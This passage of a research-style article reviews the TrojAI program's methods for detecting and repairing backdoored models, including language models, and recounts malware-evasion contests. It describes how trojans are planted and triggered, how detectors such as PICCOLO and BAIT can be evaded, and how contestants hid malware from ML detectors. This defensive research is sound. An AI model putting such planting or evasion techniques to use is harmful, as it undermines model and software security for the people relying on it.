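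For text models, the trigger was a word or short phrase. Early language-model trojans were easy to detect because the trigger phrase appeared so often in their training data. One model, given "mercury", would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The evaluators then kept fixed trigger phrases but made the response vary. One model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised an invented product related to the question. It wrote advertisements that were not in its training data.

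In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, a trigger can be part of the program's surroundings. In one game, the program crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. During training, the evaluators rewarded it for entering the lava after it had seen five lava squares in the shape of a cross. Such a cross can occur by chance, so an attacker could activate the trojan by arranging the scene, without tampering with the program's sensors.

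The cybersecurity rounds required triggers that left the file valid. For the PDF scanner, the evaluators described each file by 135 numbers, such as its page count, and identified the ones that mattered most to a clean model. They set between 3 and 30 of these to chosen values in some harmless files, which were still labeled harmless, so the model learned to treat those values as a sign that a file was harmless. They used only combinations of values that could occur in a real PDF.

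All these trojans came from poisoned training, but an attacker can also edit the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe one such method, BadEdit, which needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. They also describe a later method whose trojans are triggered by a topic, such as computer science, instead of a fixed phrase. The rounds they describe in detail used neither method.

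They also excluded trojans built into a model's architecture, for example through a malicious activation function. A buyer can look for these by comparing the network's definition with a published design, but that check can't reveal a trojan in the weights. The exclusion is reasonable for standard architectures but less so for a vendor's own design, which has no published version to compare it with.

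### Cross-entropy and ROC-AUC

A detector gave each model a probability *p* of containing a trojan. With *y* equal to 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, the original score was the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

A detector's score was its average loss over all models, so lower was better. A detector that always answered 0.5 would score 0.693. The Army Research Office set the target at half of that, about 0.347. TrojAI announced in August 2020 that several first-round entries had met the target (*TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, 2020).

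Cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes severely. Suppose a detector examines five trojaned and five clean models. It gives every trojaned model 0.9 and four of the clean ones 0.1, each of which costs 0.105. On the fifth clean model it is wrong:

| Answer on the fifth clean model | Cost of that answer | Average cross-entropy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

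The first detector is right about nine models in ten, but its cross-entropy is worse than that of a detector that always outputs 0.5. If it had output exactly 1 for the model it got wrong, its cross-entropy would have been infinite. The second detector makes the same mistake and ranks the models in the same order, but its cross-entropy is half as high. ROC-AUC depends only on the ranking. Both detectors correctly rank 20 of the 25 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so both have a ROC-AUC of 0.8.

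Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities and spent considerable time calibrating them. Reese and colleagues say that early detectors were often right about which models had trojans, so cross-entropy partly measured something other than detection. The program therefore made ROC-AUC its main metric.

The strict penalty also magnified the effect of labelling errors. NIST found that, because of a software bug, four first-round models labelled as trojaned contained no trigger, and two of them were in the test set. A detector that correctly gave those two a 1% chance of a trojan would have received a penalty of 4.6 for each, adding 0.09 to its average over 100 models.

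The change from cross-entropy to ROC-AUC had a drawback for a buyer, who has one model and must decide whether to use it. ROC-AUC does not show how high a probability should worry the buyer, because a detector could give every clean model 0.90 and every trojaned one 0.91 and still score a perfect 1.0. A calibrated probability is more useful for this decision, and cross-entropy rewarded teams for providing one.

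### Scoring a repair

In the repair rounds, a team's program received a model without being told whether it was trojaned, sometimes with a few examples of data, and returned a repaired version. The main score was fidelity:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{before} - \mathrm{ASR}_{after}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{before}} \times \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{after}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{before}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and Acc is the accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair lowers ASR from 98% to 19.6% and Acc from 90% to 81%, it has removed 80% of the trojan's effect and kept 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

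Multiplying the two can give very different repairs the same score. A repair that removes the trojan entirely but halves the model's accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that preserves accuracy but only halves how often the trigger works. An owner worried about sabotage might not consider the second a repair at all.

For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects with four options per question. A model that only guesses gets about 25%, so a model that began at 50% would keep half its score even if it were reduced to guessing. Two leaderboard entries left their models at about 25% and 23% and still received fidelities of 0.30 and 0.22.

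Fidelity also does not measure damage to clean models, which have no trojan to remove. This matters because the buyer does not know whether his model has a trojan. The leaderboard reported the damage to clean models separately.

### Laboratory trojans and real attackers

To enter the April 2024 round, a trojaned language model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time and score above 0.38 on MMLU. The evaluators trained 209 models for the round and used 12 in the test set. The high trigger threshold makes detectors easier to score, because if a trigger rarely works, it is unclear whether a detector that labels the model clean has made a mistake.

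An attacker doesn't need a highly reliable trigger. A trigger that works 20% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If a less reliable trojan also leaves a fainter trace in the weights, an attacker has a reason to prefer it. The evaluators studied less reliable trojans in a separate analysis.

TrojAI's testers also trained models to resist adversarial examples where they could. Without this training, a detector that finds an adversarial patch may report a trojan that nobody planted. Most models that buyers receive will not have been trained this way, so buyers will probably see more false alarms than the tests produced.

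The even split between trojaned and clean models probably overstates detectors' practical value more than any other feature of the tests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. In an evenly split set, nine in ten alarms are genuine. If only 20 of 1,000 models have trojans, the detector catches 18 and wrongly flags 98 clean models, so only about one alarm in six is genuine. ROC-AUC is the same in both cases. The Army Research Office had suggested later stages with 2% trojaned models, but over the whole program the share stayed near half. Even 2% may be high for public models, since Reese and colleagues say that tests of models from public repositories have found no coordinated attacks.

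The largest model in the program had nine billion parameters. All the models in the April 2024 round were seven-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, which Meta had also released at ten times that size. Training hundreds of small models gives enough cases to compare detectors, but the results may not hold for larger models.

In the language-model rounds, the evaluators planted trojans by fine-tuning public models, because training language models from scratch cost too much. In other rounds they trained from scratch when they could, since random starting weights give each model different internals and make trojans harder to spot by comparing models. Fine-tuning made detection easier, because the changes from the original model can be examined for anything odd. It was also more realistic, since an attacker would probably download a popular model, plant a trojan and upload the result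 under a similar name.

That attacker could also test his trojan against known detectors before uploading it. The evaluators did something similar when they prepared the Android malware round of November 2023. The best existing detector they tried had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on one kind of trigger. An attacker could do the same with any detector whose code is public, and the Army Research Office had asked the teams to publish theirs.

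## What TrojAI's detection and repair methods achieved

TrojAI's teams tried many ways of finding a trojan in a finished model, and most of the successful ones used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights without running it. Trigger inversion runs the model to search for the trigger. Work on repair came later in the program and made less progress.

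### Weight analysis

Planting a trojan changes a model's weights, and the simplest detectors summarize those weights in a few numbers. The team from the International Computer Science Institute computed the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, the spread and skew of the values, and several norms. It also computed the singular values of each layer's weight matrix, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. It then trained an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, on these numbers, using models known to be clean or trojaned. Checking all the models in the PDF malware round took only about ten minutes.

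A more specific sign appears when a trigger works on images of every class. The last layer of a classifier gives each class its own row of weights, which multiply features that are usually zero or positive. To send any image with the trigger to one class, training tends to raise that class's weights. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* turns this into a detector. It adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier:

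$$Q = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_n}$$

Here *s*₁ is the largest row sum, *s*₂ the second largest and *s*ₙ the smallest. Row sums of 6, 3, 2.8, 2.5 and 2 give a *Q* of 0.75. Replacing the 6 with 3.2 lowers *Q* to 0.17. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reports tests on TrojAI's image models and treats filter triggers as a harder case than polygon triggers.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) does away with hand-picked statistics. It lists all of a model's weights in one long vector *T* and fits a logistic regression:

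$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot T + b)}}$$

The result *p* is the probability of a trojan, and *w* and *b* are learned from labelled models. A model has millions of weights, but a round supplied at most a thousand models, so the method first picks the 25 most informative blocks of weights and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. When the models were fine-tuned from the same public model, the method also subtracts that model's weights, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning.

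This comparison assumes that a given position in the vector means the same thing in every model, which is not true of networks trained from random starting weights. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them along with their connections produces a network that computes the same function. One model might have the weights 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4 where an equivalent one has 0.4, 0.9 and −0.2. Sorting both lists makes them identical but discards each weight's position. The table shows ROC-AUC with and without sorting. The first four rows come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate public contest whose models started from random weights. The last three come from TrojAI's September 2022 image round.

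| Models | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI street scenes, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI street scenes, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI street scenes, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the neurons made the detector work on two of the sets of randomly initialized models where it had performed at chance, but made it worse on all three TrojAI sets. This is probably because most of the TrojAI models tested were fine-tuned from public models, so their neurons were already in matching order and sorting only discarded information.

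Weight analysis gets worse as models grow. The International Computer Science Institute's team kept the dataset and trigger type fixed and saw detection fall with model size. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a trojan over many tiny changes that each look normal, whereas a small network has to make a few big ones. A large network doing an easy task has even more unused capacity in which to hide a trojan. Larger models also yield more features, so the detector needs more labelled models to learn from, but TrojAI supplied fewer as the program went on. They caution that differences between architectures complicate the comparison.

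### Trigger inversion

A trojan gives an attacker an unusually easy way to change a model's answer, so a detector can look for one. Neural Cleanse, an early method that the TrojAI teams built on, searches for a small patch that makes the model give a chosen answer *t* whatever the image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes the patch as a mask *m* and a pattern *p*. In symbols, the search is

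$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\; t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The mask gives each pixel a value from 0, which keeps the original pixel, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern. The first term is the loss of the model *f* on the patched clean images *x*, which falls as *f* classifies more of them as *t*. The second term is the sum of the mask values, which penalizes large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and the pattern together.

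The detector runs this search for every class and compares the sizes of the resulting masks. A big enough patch can make the model predict any class, since covering a photograph with a picture of a dog will usually produce "dog". But if nine of a model's ten classes need patches of 80 to 120 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is suspicious, because somebody may have trained the model to respond to a small pattern. The detector only has to find a small patch that works, even if it doesn't exactly match the real trigger.

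Searching every class for a trigger is slow. Allowing for triggers that work on only one class of image makes it slower, because a model with 100 classes has 9,900 pairs of true class and wrong answer to check. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, works on one candidate for a few steps at a time. It usually picks one whose patch is small or shrinking quickly, but sometimes picks at random. In one TrojAI model, the trojan's class had the smallest patch after the first round of searching, but in another, many other classes had smaller patches until the fifth round. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with two well-known methods.

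Object detectors were harder still to scan, because the patch can go anywhere near any object. Teams in the 2022 round had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners took about 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds. It first tries to change the label of every box the detector proposes, then concentrates on the boxes that respond most.

Trigger inversion also produces a trigger that a person can inspect, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. Because the reconstructed trigger can be too smeared to recognize, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute built FEUD, a tool that uses image generators to make it legible. FEUD had the second-highest recognition rate in a 2024 contest.

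Besides using image filters as triggers, an attacker can defeat the search by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that close approximations don't guide the search toward it. Researchers at Indiana University built a training method called GRASP that got trojans past gradient-based detectors without making the trojans less effective. They were one of TrojAI's teams, which the program had told not to invent attacks.

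### From pixels to words

The search fails on text because a word cannot be changed gradually, as a pixel's color can. To make the search possible, Purdue's PICCOLO inserts an unknown word, represented to the model as an average of the internal representations of every word in the vocabulary, weighted by probability. These probabilities can change smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust them until the model gives the wrong answer.

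PICCOLO produces a list of likely trigger words, but these may not work well when inserted as real words, so it also tests whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. A trojaned model tends to do so because its wrong answer depends on one word. On 3,839 models from three TrojAI text rounds and two outside attacks, half of them trojaned, PICCOLO achieved a ROC-AUC of about 0.9. It came first in two of the rounds.

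DBS, from the same group, deals with mixtures that never settle on a word. It turns a score *s* for each word into a probability with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where τ is called the temperature. Two words with scores of 2 and 1 get probabilities of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 99.995% and 0.005% at 0.1. A low temperature gives real words, but the search gets stuck on the first ones it reaches. DBS starts high and lowers the temperature as it goes.

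Later papers found limits in these methods. *CLIBE* (2024) argues that PICCOLO and DBS catch trojans with no fixed trigger words, such as Hidden Killer, whose trigger is a sentence structure, only if some short phrase can also flip the clean sentences they happen to use. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that PICCOLO barely converged on trojans planted in a general-purpose model before it was trained for a task. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), PICCOLO scored 0 to 6 out of 30 on trigger reconstruction for newer models, including versions of Qwen3. All three papers propose rival methods. The *CSO-LLM* result is also a slightly unfair measure of detection, since PICCOLO was never meant to recover the exact trigger.

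The Purdue group's detector for large language models, BAIT, looks for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to answer "Click here for more information", each word after "Click" becomes unusually likely given the words before it, even when the prompt contains no trigger. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the first one and follows the most likely continuations. A sequence that stays highly probable across many ordinary prompts is evidence of a trojan. BAIT averaged 0.98 on 125 models, against 0.61 for the methods it was compared with, though the group had trained 110 of those models itself. BAIT depends on the response being much the same every time, so it would probably have more trouble finding a trojan that inserts a different advertisement into each answer.

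### Results by round

The best trigger inversion entries had ROC-AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93 in the four image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, and 0.92 to 0.95 in the five text rounds of 2021 and January 2022. Another team using trigger inversion scored only 0.61 to 0.71 on the same image rounds.

The table compares the two families in later rounds, using the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each. The figures come from different teams' accounts, so small differences mean little.

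| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

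Weight analysis also reached 0.99 on PDF malware and 0.97 on the question-answering models of August 2023. Trigger inversion reached 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024.

The program's leaders call trigger inversion arguably its most successful approach, especially as models grew. The table only partly supports this. Inversion did clearly better on the 2023 object detectors, where the linear method that had done so well elsewhere scored 0.52, but it did worse on the 2022 image classifiers. Some of the scores credited to inversion come from methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. For the game-playing programs, SRI International measured how small changes in a program's input affect its choices and its estimate of the reward, then trained a classifier on the results. A trojaned program, unlike a clean one, showed no aversion to lava.

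Both families of methods did poorly on network traffic. Neither scored far above 0.7, although the models were fairly ordinary image-style networks and the teams had four years of experience by then.

### Overfitting and combined detectors

To check whether good scores carried over, the evaluators took detectors from three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on the models from the other rounds. Most detectors did well only on the round they were built for. The team that included Purdue improved. Its entries for the first round did poorly on the last, but its entries for the last also did well on the first and passably on the middle one.

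They also compared each detector's scores on the labelled training models, the secret test models and the holdout models. In the February 2021 round, the same team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. Its fifth entry did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it met the program's target. Detectors did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so the teams do not seem to have fitted them to the test set.

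A broader study found that detectors coped with new architectures and source datasets but were very sensitive to the details of the trigger and to how the model had been trained, including the learning rate and number of passes over the data. A real attacker chooses both the trigger and the training settings. The study covered only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of settings. For one round, the evaluators counted about 900 million combinations and had some 300 models to examine.

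Combining detectors improved results, and combinations drawn from several teams outperformed those from a single team, presumably because different methods make different mistakes. The gains were reliable on the test models but varied on the holdout, so part of the improvement probably came from fitting to the test models.

### Weak trojans

The evaluators had trained many models whose triggers were too unreliable for the official rounds. They used these models to test whether the detectors could find weaker trojans.

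The first test used the question-answering round of August 2023, which required trojaned models to score above 0.75 on F1, a measure combining precision and recall, both on ordinary questions and on producing the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. For the test, the evaluators selected models that still met the requirement on ordinary questions but scored below 0.75 on the attacker's answers. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on those answers, and none above 0.6. The evaluators then ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models and the round's original clean ones. The median drop in ROC-AUC was under 0.05. Detectors with high original scores did not lose noticeably more than the others, which the evaluators took as a sign that the teams had not overfitted to strong trojans.

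The second test, on the language models of April 2024, had very different results. The evaluators found 12 models that still met the round's requirement on the MMLU exam but whose triggers all fell short of the round's 95% standard. They ran only each team's best detector, because these detectors took much longer to run. Four teams' detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 in the official round, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance.

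With only twelve models, and an official test set no larger, both the perfect scores and the collapse are rough estimates. A "weaker" trigger here could still work nine times in ten, a much milder change than in the question-answering test. This change might matter because of how the detectors work. BAIT looks for a response that the model has almost memorized. SRI's detector, which also had a perfect score, looks for phrases whose ending is very likely after their beginning and unlikely otherwise. A trojan trained less thoroughly gives both detectors a fainter signal.

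A related experiment examined what happens inside a language model when a trojan goes off. The evaluators took 40 of the models trained for the April 2024 round and, for each trojan, collected the model's internal state *h* at the end of many prompts, some with the trigger and some without. They averaged the states in which the trojan was active, averaged the others, and used the difference as a detector, known as a linear probe:

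$$d = \mu_{\text{active}} - \mu_{\text{inactive}}, \qquad \mathrm{score}(h) = d \cdot h$$

They fitted a probe after each of the model's 32 layers. In one version of the test, they added the trigger's last word to the clean prompts so that the probes couldn't succeed merely by recognizing that word. The probes' performance levelled off after about the fourth layer, so the model seems to encode the trigger early.

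The best probe for each trojan had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.998 if the attacker's text had followed the trigger immediately in training, and 0.865 if it could appear anywhere later. Most of the apparent effect of the trigger's reliability came from this difference in placement. Reliability had a correlation of about 0.8 with the probe's score overall, but the correlation was much weaker within each of the two groups, and slightly negative in one. A buyer could not use these probes to inspect an unknown model, because fitting a probe requires examples of the trojan at work.

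### Natural trojans

Some clean models behave as if they had a trojan. A classifier trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and a patch of grass could then make it label other animals as cows. Reese and colleagues call such a learned shortcut a natural trojan. Trigger inversion finds both natural and planted trojans because in each case a small change to the input forces one answer.

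These shortcuts caused many false alarms, particularly in the second image round, whose models had no adversarial training to remove them. They can be nearly as effective as planted triggers. In ODSCAN's tests, patches on clean object detectors could succeed more than half the time, while triggers reconstructed from trojaned detectors often succeeded only 50 to 70% of the time. Because the success rate alone could not distinguish clean detectors from trojaned ones, ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence in each box.

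Purdue's Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It first takes clean images of two classes, such as deer and antelope, and finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the images, make the model call the deer antelope and the antelope deer. Those neurons encode the ordinary difference between the classes. It then does the same for deer with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural and resembles the features that distinguish antelope from deer. If they differ, the trigger works through features unrelated to that distinction and was probably planted. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41% and another by 25%.

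The distinction between natural and inserted trojans may not matter much to a buyer, because an attacker who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it just as well. A detector that flags one has found a real weakness, even though nobody planted it. The distinction matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a supplier. The final report is inconsistent about how far the program got with this problem. It says that TrojAI overcame it with statistical techniques and patch attacks, but it also calls false positives a persistent challenge and lists telling the two kinds apart as future research.

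### Repairing a model

The usual ways to repair a trojaned model are fine-tuning, pruning and distillation. Fine-tuning continues training on clean data in the hope that the model forgets the trojan. Pruning deletes neurons that seem to be involved in the trojan, such as those that respond to a reconstructed trigger. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher on clean inputs, so the student is never trained on the trigger's effect. One version of distillation needed only 5% of the clean training data.

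Plain fine-tuning changes a trojaned model very little, because the model already does well on clean data. SEAM, from the Peraton and Indiana team, first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels, which makes it forget both its real task and the trojan. It then retrains the model on the real task with a small, correctly labelled set. That set contains no trojan examples, so the trojan should not return. ETF-FT, from the University of California, San Diego, replaces the last layer's weights with a fixed, symmetrical arrangement and fine-tunes everything below it. The team had observed that well-trained networks tend towards this symmetry and that trojans disturb it.

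On the image repair round, a simple pruning method left triggers working 24% of the time. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 71% for trojaned models and 51% for clean ones, so an owner who pruned a clean model as a precaution could have ruined it. SRI did far better with a separate network that corrects the model's internal values as it processes each image. Triggers worked 7% of the time, and accuracy stayed at 96% for trojaned models and 98% for clean ones. But SRI had trained that network on 288 similar traffic sign classifiers, half of them with known trojans, and the method leaves the trojan in the model's weights.

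Language models were harder to repair. The top leaderboard entry left triggers working 66% of the time on average, compared with 76% for the evaluators' example program. The entry that reduced the rate furthest, to about 41%, was one of the two whose repaired models scored at chance level on MMLU.

Even a good result cannot show that a trojan is gone. The evaluators could measure what was left because they knew the triggers, but an owner who doesn't know them can only test guesses, and a model may contain several triggers. Some defences come with proofs, such as randomized smoothing, which adds noise during training to limit what an attacker can achieve, but someone who buys a finished model cannot add noise to its training. Reese and colleagues say that no current repair method can guarantee complete removal.

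### The program's own verdict

The final report concludes that TrojAI achieved its core objectives and that its tools can help to secure AI systems, though anyone deploying a model should still assess the risks. It recommends combining several safeguards, including checking where models and data come from and monitoring after deployment. But for large language models, it calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are too many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

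That is hard to reconcile with perfect scores on the language-model round, unless the round was much easier than the real problem, and the evidence suggests it was. The April 2024 trojans had fixed triggers and fixed responses, the models were small by current standards, and some detectors failed when the trojans were slightly less reliable. The report lists larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas it did not cover.

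Although fewer outsiders took part than the organizers had hoped, Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI's datasets let researchers around the world keep developing new methods. The uses of the datasets described above are not enough to confirm this, because the final-layer test and the linear classifier both came from teams inside the program. The detectors have clearly been used more widely. *CLIBE*, *LMSanitator* and *CSO-LLM* all use PICCOLO as a baseline, and *CSO-LLM* did so five years after PICCOLO won its rounds.

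## Malware evasion contests since 2019

In a malware evasion contest, the attacker changes a malicious program until an untampered detector classifies it as harmless. In TrojAI's malware rounds, by contrast, contestants had to determine whether somebody had tampered with the detector. *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, Elastic's announcement of the first contest in the main series, mentions that security researchers had recently bypassed CylancePROTECT, a commercial detector.

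Endgame (2019) announced the contest series, which three security companies launched at the DEF CON hacking conference on 9 August 2019. Endgame sold a detector based on machine learning, VMRay made software for analysing malware, and MRG Effitas tested antivirus products. Hyrum Anderson of Endgame and Zoltan Balazs of MRG Effitas organized the contest and continued it at their new employers. From 2020 it ran as the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), backed by Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI.

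| Year | Registered | What contestants attacked | Winner of the malware attack track | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 70 | 3 malware detectors | William Fleshman | 150 of 150 |
| 2020 | about 60 | 3 malware detectors | Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin | 150 of 150 |
| 2021 | over 120 | 6 malware detectors, 7 phishing detectors | Ceschin and Botacin | 196 of 300 |
| 2022 | not given | Phishing detectors, face recognition | No malware track | |

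### The altered file has to work

Changing one byte of a Windows program can corrupt the file or stop it from working, whereas an image remains valid after a pixel shifts by a few levels. Endgame called malware "mathematically inconvenient" for this reason and wanted academics, who had mostly studied images, to take an interest in it. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) likewise contrasted the contest with the "iconic" attacks on image pixels.

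In return for this difficulty, the attacker gets a freedom that image attackers lack. Nobody inspects a program's bytes by eye, so the change can be enormous. The contest therefore had no epsilon. It limited how the file behaved, and a contestant's score can be written as

$$\mathrm{Score} = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[d_j(x_i') = \text{harmless}\right] \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[B(x_i') = B(x_i)\right]$$

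Here *x*ᵢ is one of the 50 malware files the organizers supplied, *x*ᵢ′ is the contestant's altered version, *d*ⱼ is the verdict of detector *j*, and *M* is the number of detectors. *B* stands for the traces a file leaves when it runs. A bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. A working file that gets past two of three detectors earns two points, but a file that crashes earns nothing, even if it gets past all three.

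VMRay's sandbox, an isolated system that runs a file and records what it does, compared the traces. The organizers therefore did not need the human judges that the bird-or-bicycle contest had used, but the check was unreliable. Balazs recalls in MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* that in 2019 the system rejected working files, accepted broken ones and wrongly showed some contestants the maximum score.

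### EMBER and MalConv

All the malware detectors in the contest were static, meaning that they classified a file without running it. The three targets in 2019 represented the two main designs. The first used decision trees, which a program called LightGBM built from EMBER, a public dataset that Anderson had co-created. EMBER describes about 1.1 million files by features such as size, timestamp, imported libraries and the text they contain. The second, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, applies 128 learned filters to blocks of 500 bytes and combines the results into a verdict. The third was a version of MalConv with no negative weights, so that it would count only evidence that a file is malicious.

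The organizers had set the thresholds so that every detector caught all 50 malware files, which made the two neural networks almost useless in practice. In *Shallow Security*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) ran the three detectors on the 2,870 program and library files of a fresh Windows installation. MalConv flagged about 1,685 of these files and the non-negative version about 2,344, based on the percentages in the paper. The EMBER model flagged none.

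### 2019: everything falls

Contestants had the weights of all three detectors, so their attacks were white-box. Eleven of the roughly 70 registrants got past at least one detector. Fleshman reached 150 points on 28 August, and another contestant did so a few hours later. Ceschin and colleagues credit the non-negative network to a 2018 paper whose first author was a William Fleshman, so the winner had presumably helped design one of his targets.

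Ceschin, Botacin and their group at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, who compete as SECRET, came second with the same score. They found that adding irrelevant data to a file was often enough to fool the networks that read raw bytes. The EMBER model resisted this better, but it had partly learned to detect packing. Many programs, including harmless ones, use a packer, which compresses the program and unpacks it at launch. When the team packed malware files that had not been packed before, the model's detection rate rose from 67% to 88%.

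The team finally placed each malicious program inside a new, ordinary-looking one and added content from harmless software. In one example, the three detectors' average confidence that the result was harmless was 93%, compared with 81% for a genuine Windows system file. The altered files were generally at least twice as large as the originals.

A separate contest at KDD 2019, a data mining conference, also had an attack track and a defence track. According to TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge*, the university's team built the defence that best withstood the organizers' secret files and the other competitors' files.

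### 2020: contestants build the defences

In 2020 contestants could also submit detectors. A detector had to raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless files, miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones and return a result within five seconds. Only two entries qualified. Balazs, in CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), considered the organizers lucky to get two, since they were asking people to hand over something companies sell. The organizers added an EMBER model as a third target.

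Attackers could see the EMBER model but had only black-box access to the other two. Ties went to the contestant who had sent the fewest queries to the detectors. Balazs noticed that people submitted files more slowly and cautiously than the year before. Only queries to the contest's server counted, though. SECRET (2020) explains that the team first tested its files in its own sandbox and used the previous year's detectors as stand-ins, so it could do much of its searching without adding to its query count.

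Five people got past at least one detector. Ryan Reeves overtook the team SECRET in the final hours, and the organizers declared him the winner. When Reeves sent in his solution, Balazs discovered that for the last five days a bug had made the system accept every file as working, even files that crashed. SECRET became the winner because it was the only team to get every file past every detector.

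*Against All Odds* (2020) describes PEberus, the winning defence by Erwin Quiring and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig, and attributes its resistance to a combination of different defences. The team used several kinds of classifier and added measures against the "semantic gap", which is roughly the difference between what a file looks like and what it does. PEberus also kept a memory of earlier submissions, which could influence its verdicts on later ones. The organizers of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge had banned defences from doing this. It seems fairer in malware detection, since antivirus companies see many variants of the same malware and have good reason to remember them.

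Attackers got past PEberus 65 times, SECRET's detector 165 times and the EMBER model 270 times. But SECRET got all 50 files past PEberus, so it probably accounts for at least 50 of the 65. PEberus stopped nearly everyone else but gave no protection against the best attacker. The 2017 image contest had shown the same gap between average and worst case, though less sharply.

SECRET's defence also showed how much a detector depends on where its training files come from. In *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) started with a detector trained on Brazilian malware. It worked well in Brazil but badly on the previous year's contest malware, and a version trained on EMBER did badly on Brazilian malware. They concluded that a detector should be built for the region where people will use it.

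### 2021: a defence that distrusted almost everything

Six contestants' detectors qualified in 2021, and for the first time nobody achieved a perfect score. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) praises the defences, reporting that across almost 90,000 submissions, attackers got past the best ones less than 0.2% of the time.

That figure makes the defences look far stronger than they were. SECRET (2021) published a preliminary table of the contestants' scores and queries:

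| Contestant | Evasions, out of 300 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| secret | 196 | 600 |
| amsqr | 167 | 3,004 |
| rwchsfde | 114 | 55,701 |
| vftuemab | 113 | 3,772 |
| qjykdxju | 97 | 3,302 |

The ten contestants in the full table sent about 87,000 queries, and one of them sent almost two-thirds of those, so the 0.2% figure mostly reflects that contestant's failed attempts. The denominator also appears to be six times too large, because checking one file against all six detectors seems to have counted as six queries. If so, each detector received only about 14,500 queries, and attackers got past the best one about 1% of the time. The top contestants each got between 25 and 32 of the 50 files past all six detectors, so a defender using all six against one of them would have missed at least half of the malware.

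SECRET also won the defence track, with 162 evasions against 193 for the runner-up. The team admitted that its detector treated almost everything as malicious except the programs in a fresh Windows installation. It called this overfitting and said the detector had met the 1% limit on false alarms because the organizers' test set was too limited. Kaspersky, an antivirus company that entered the attack tracks, independently found that SECRET's detector flagged most of the ordinary applications the company tried, and that several other entries also flagged harmless programs. Kaspersky suspected that the organizers and the contestants had both relied on EMBER.

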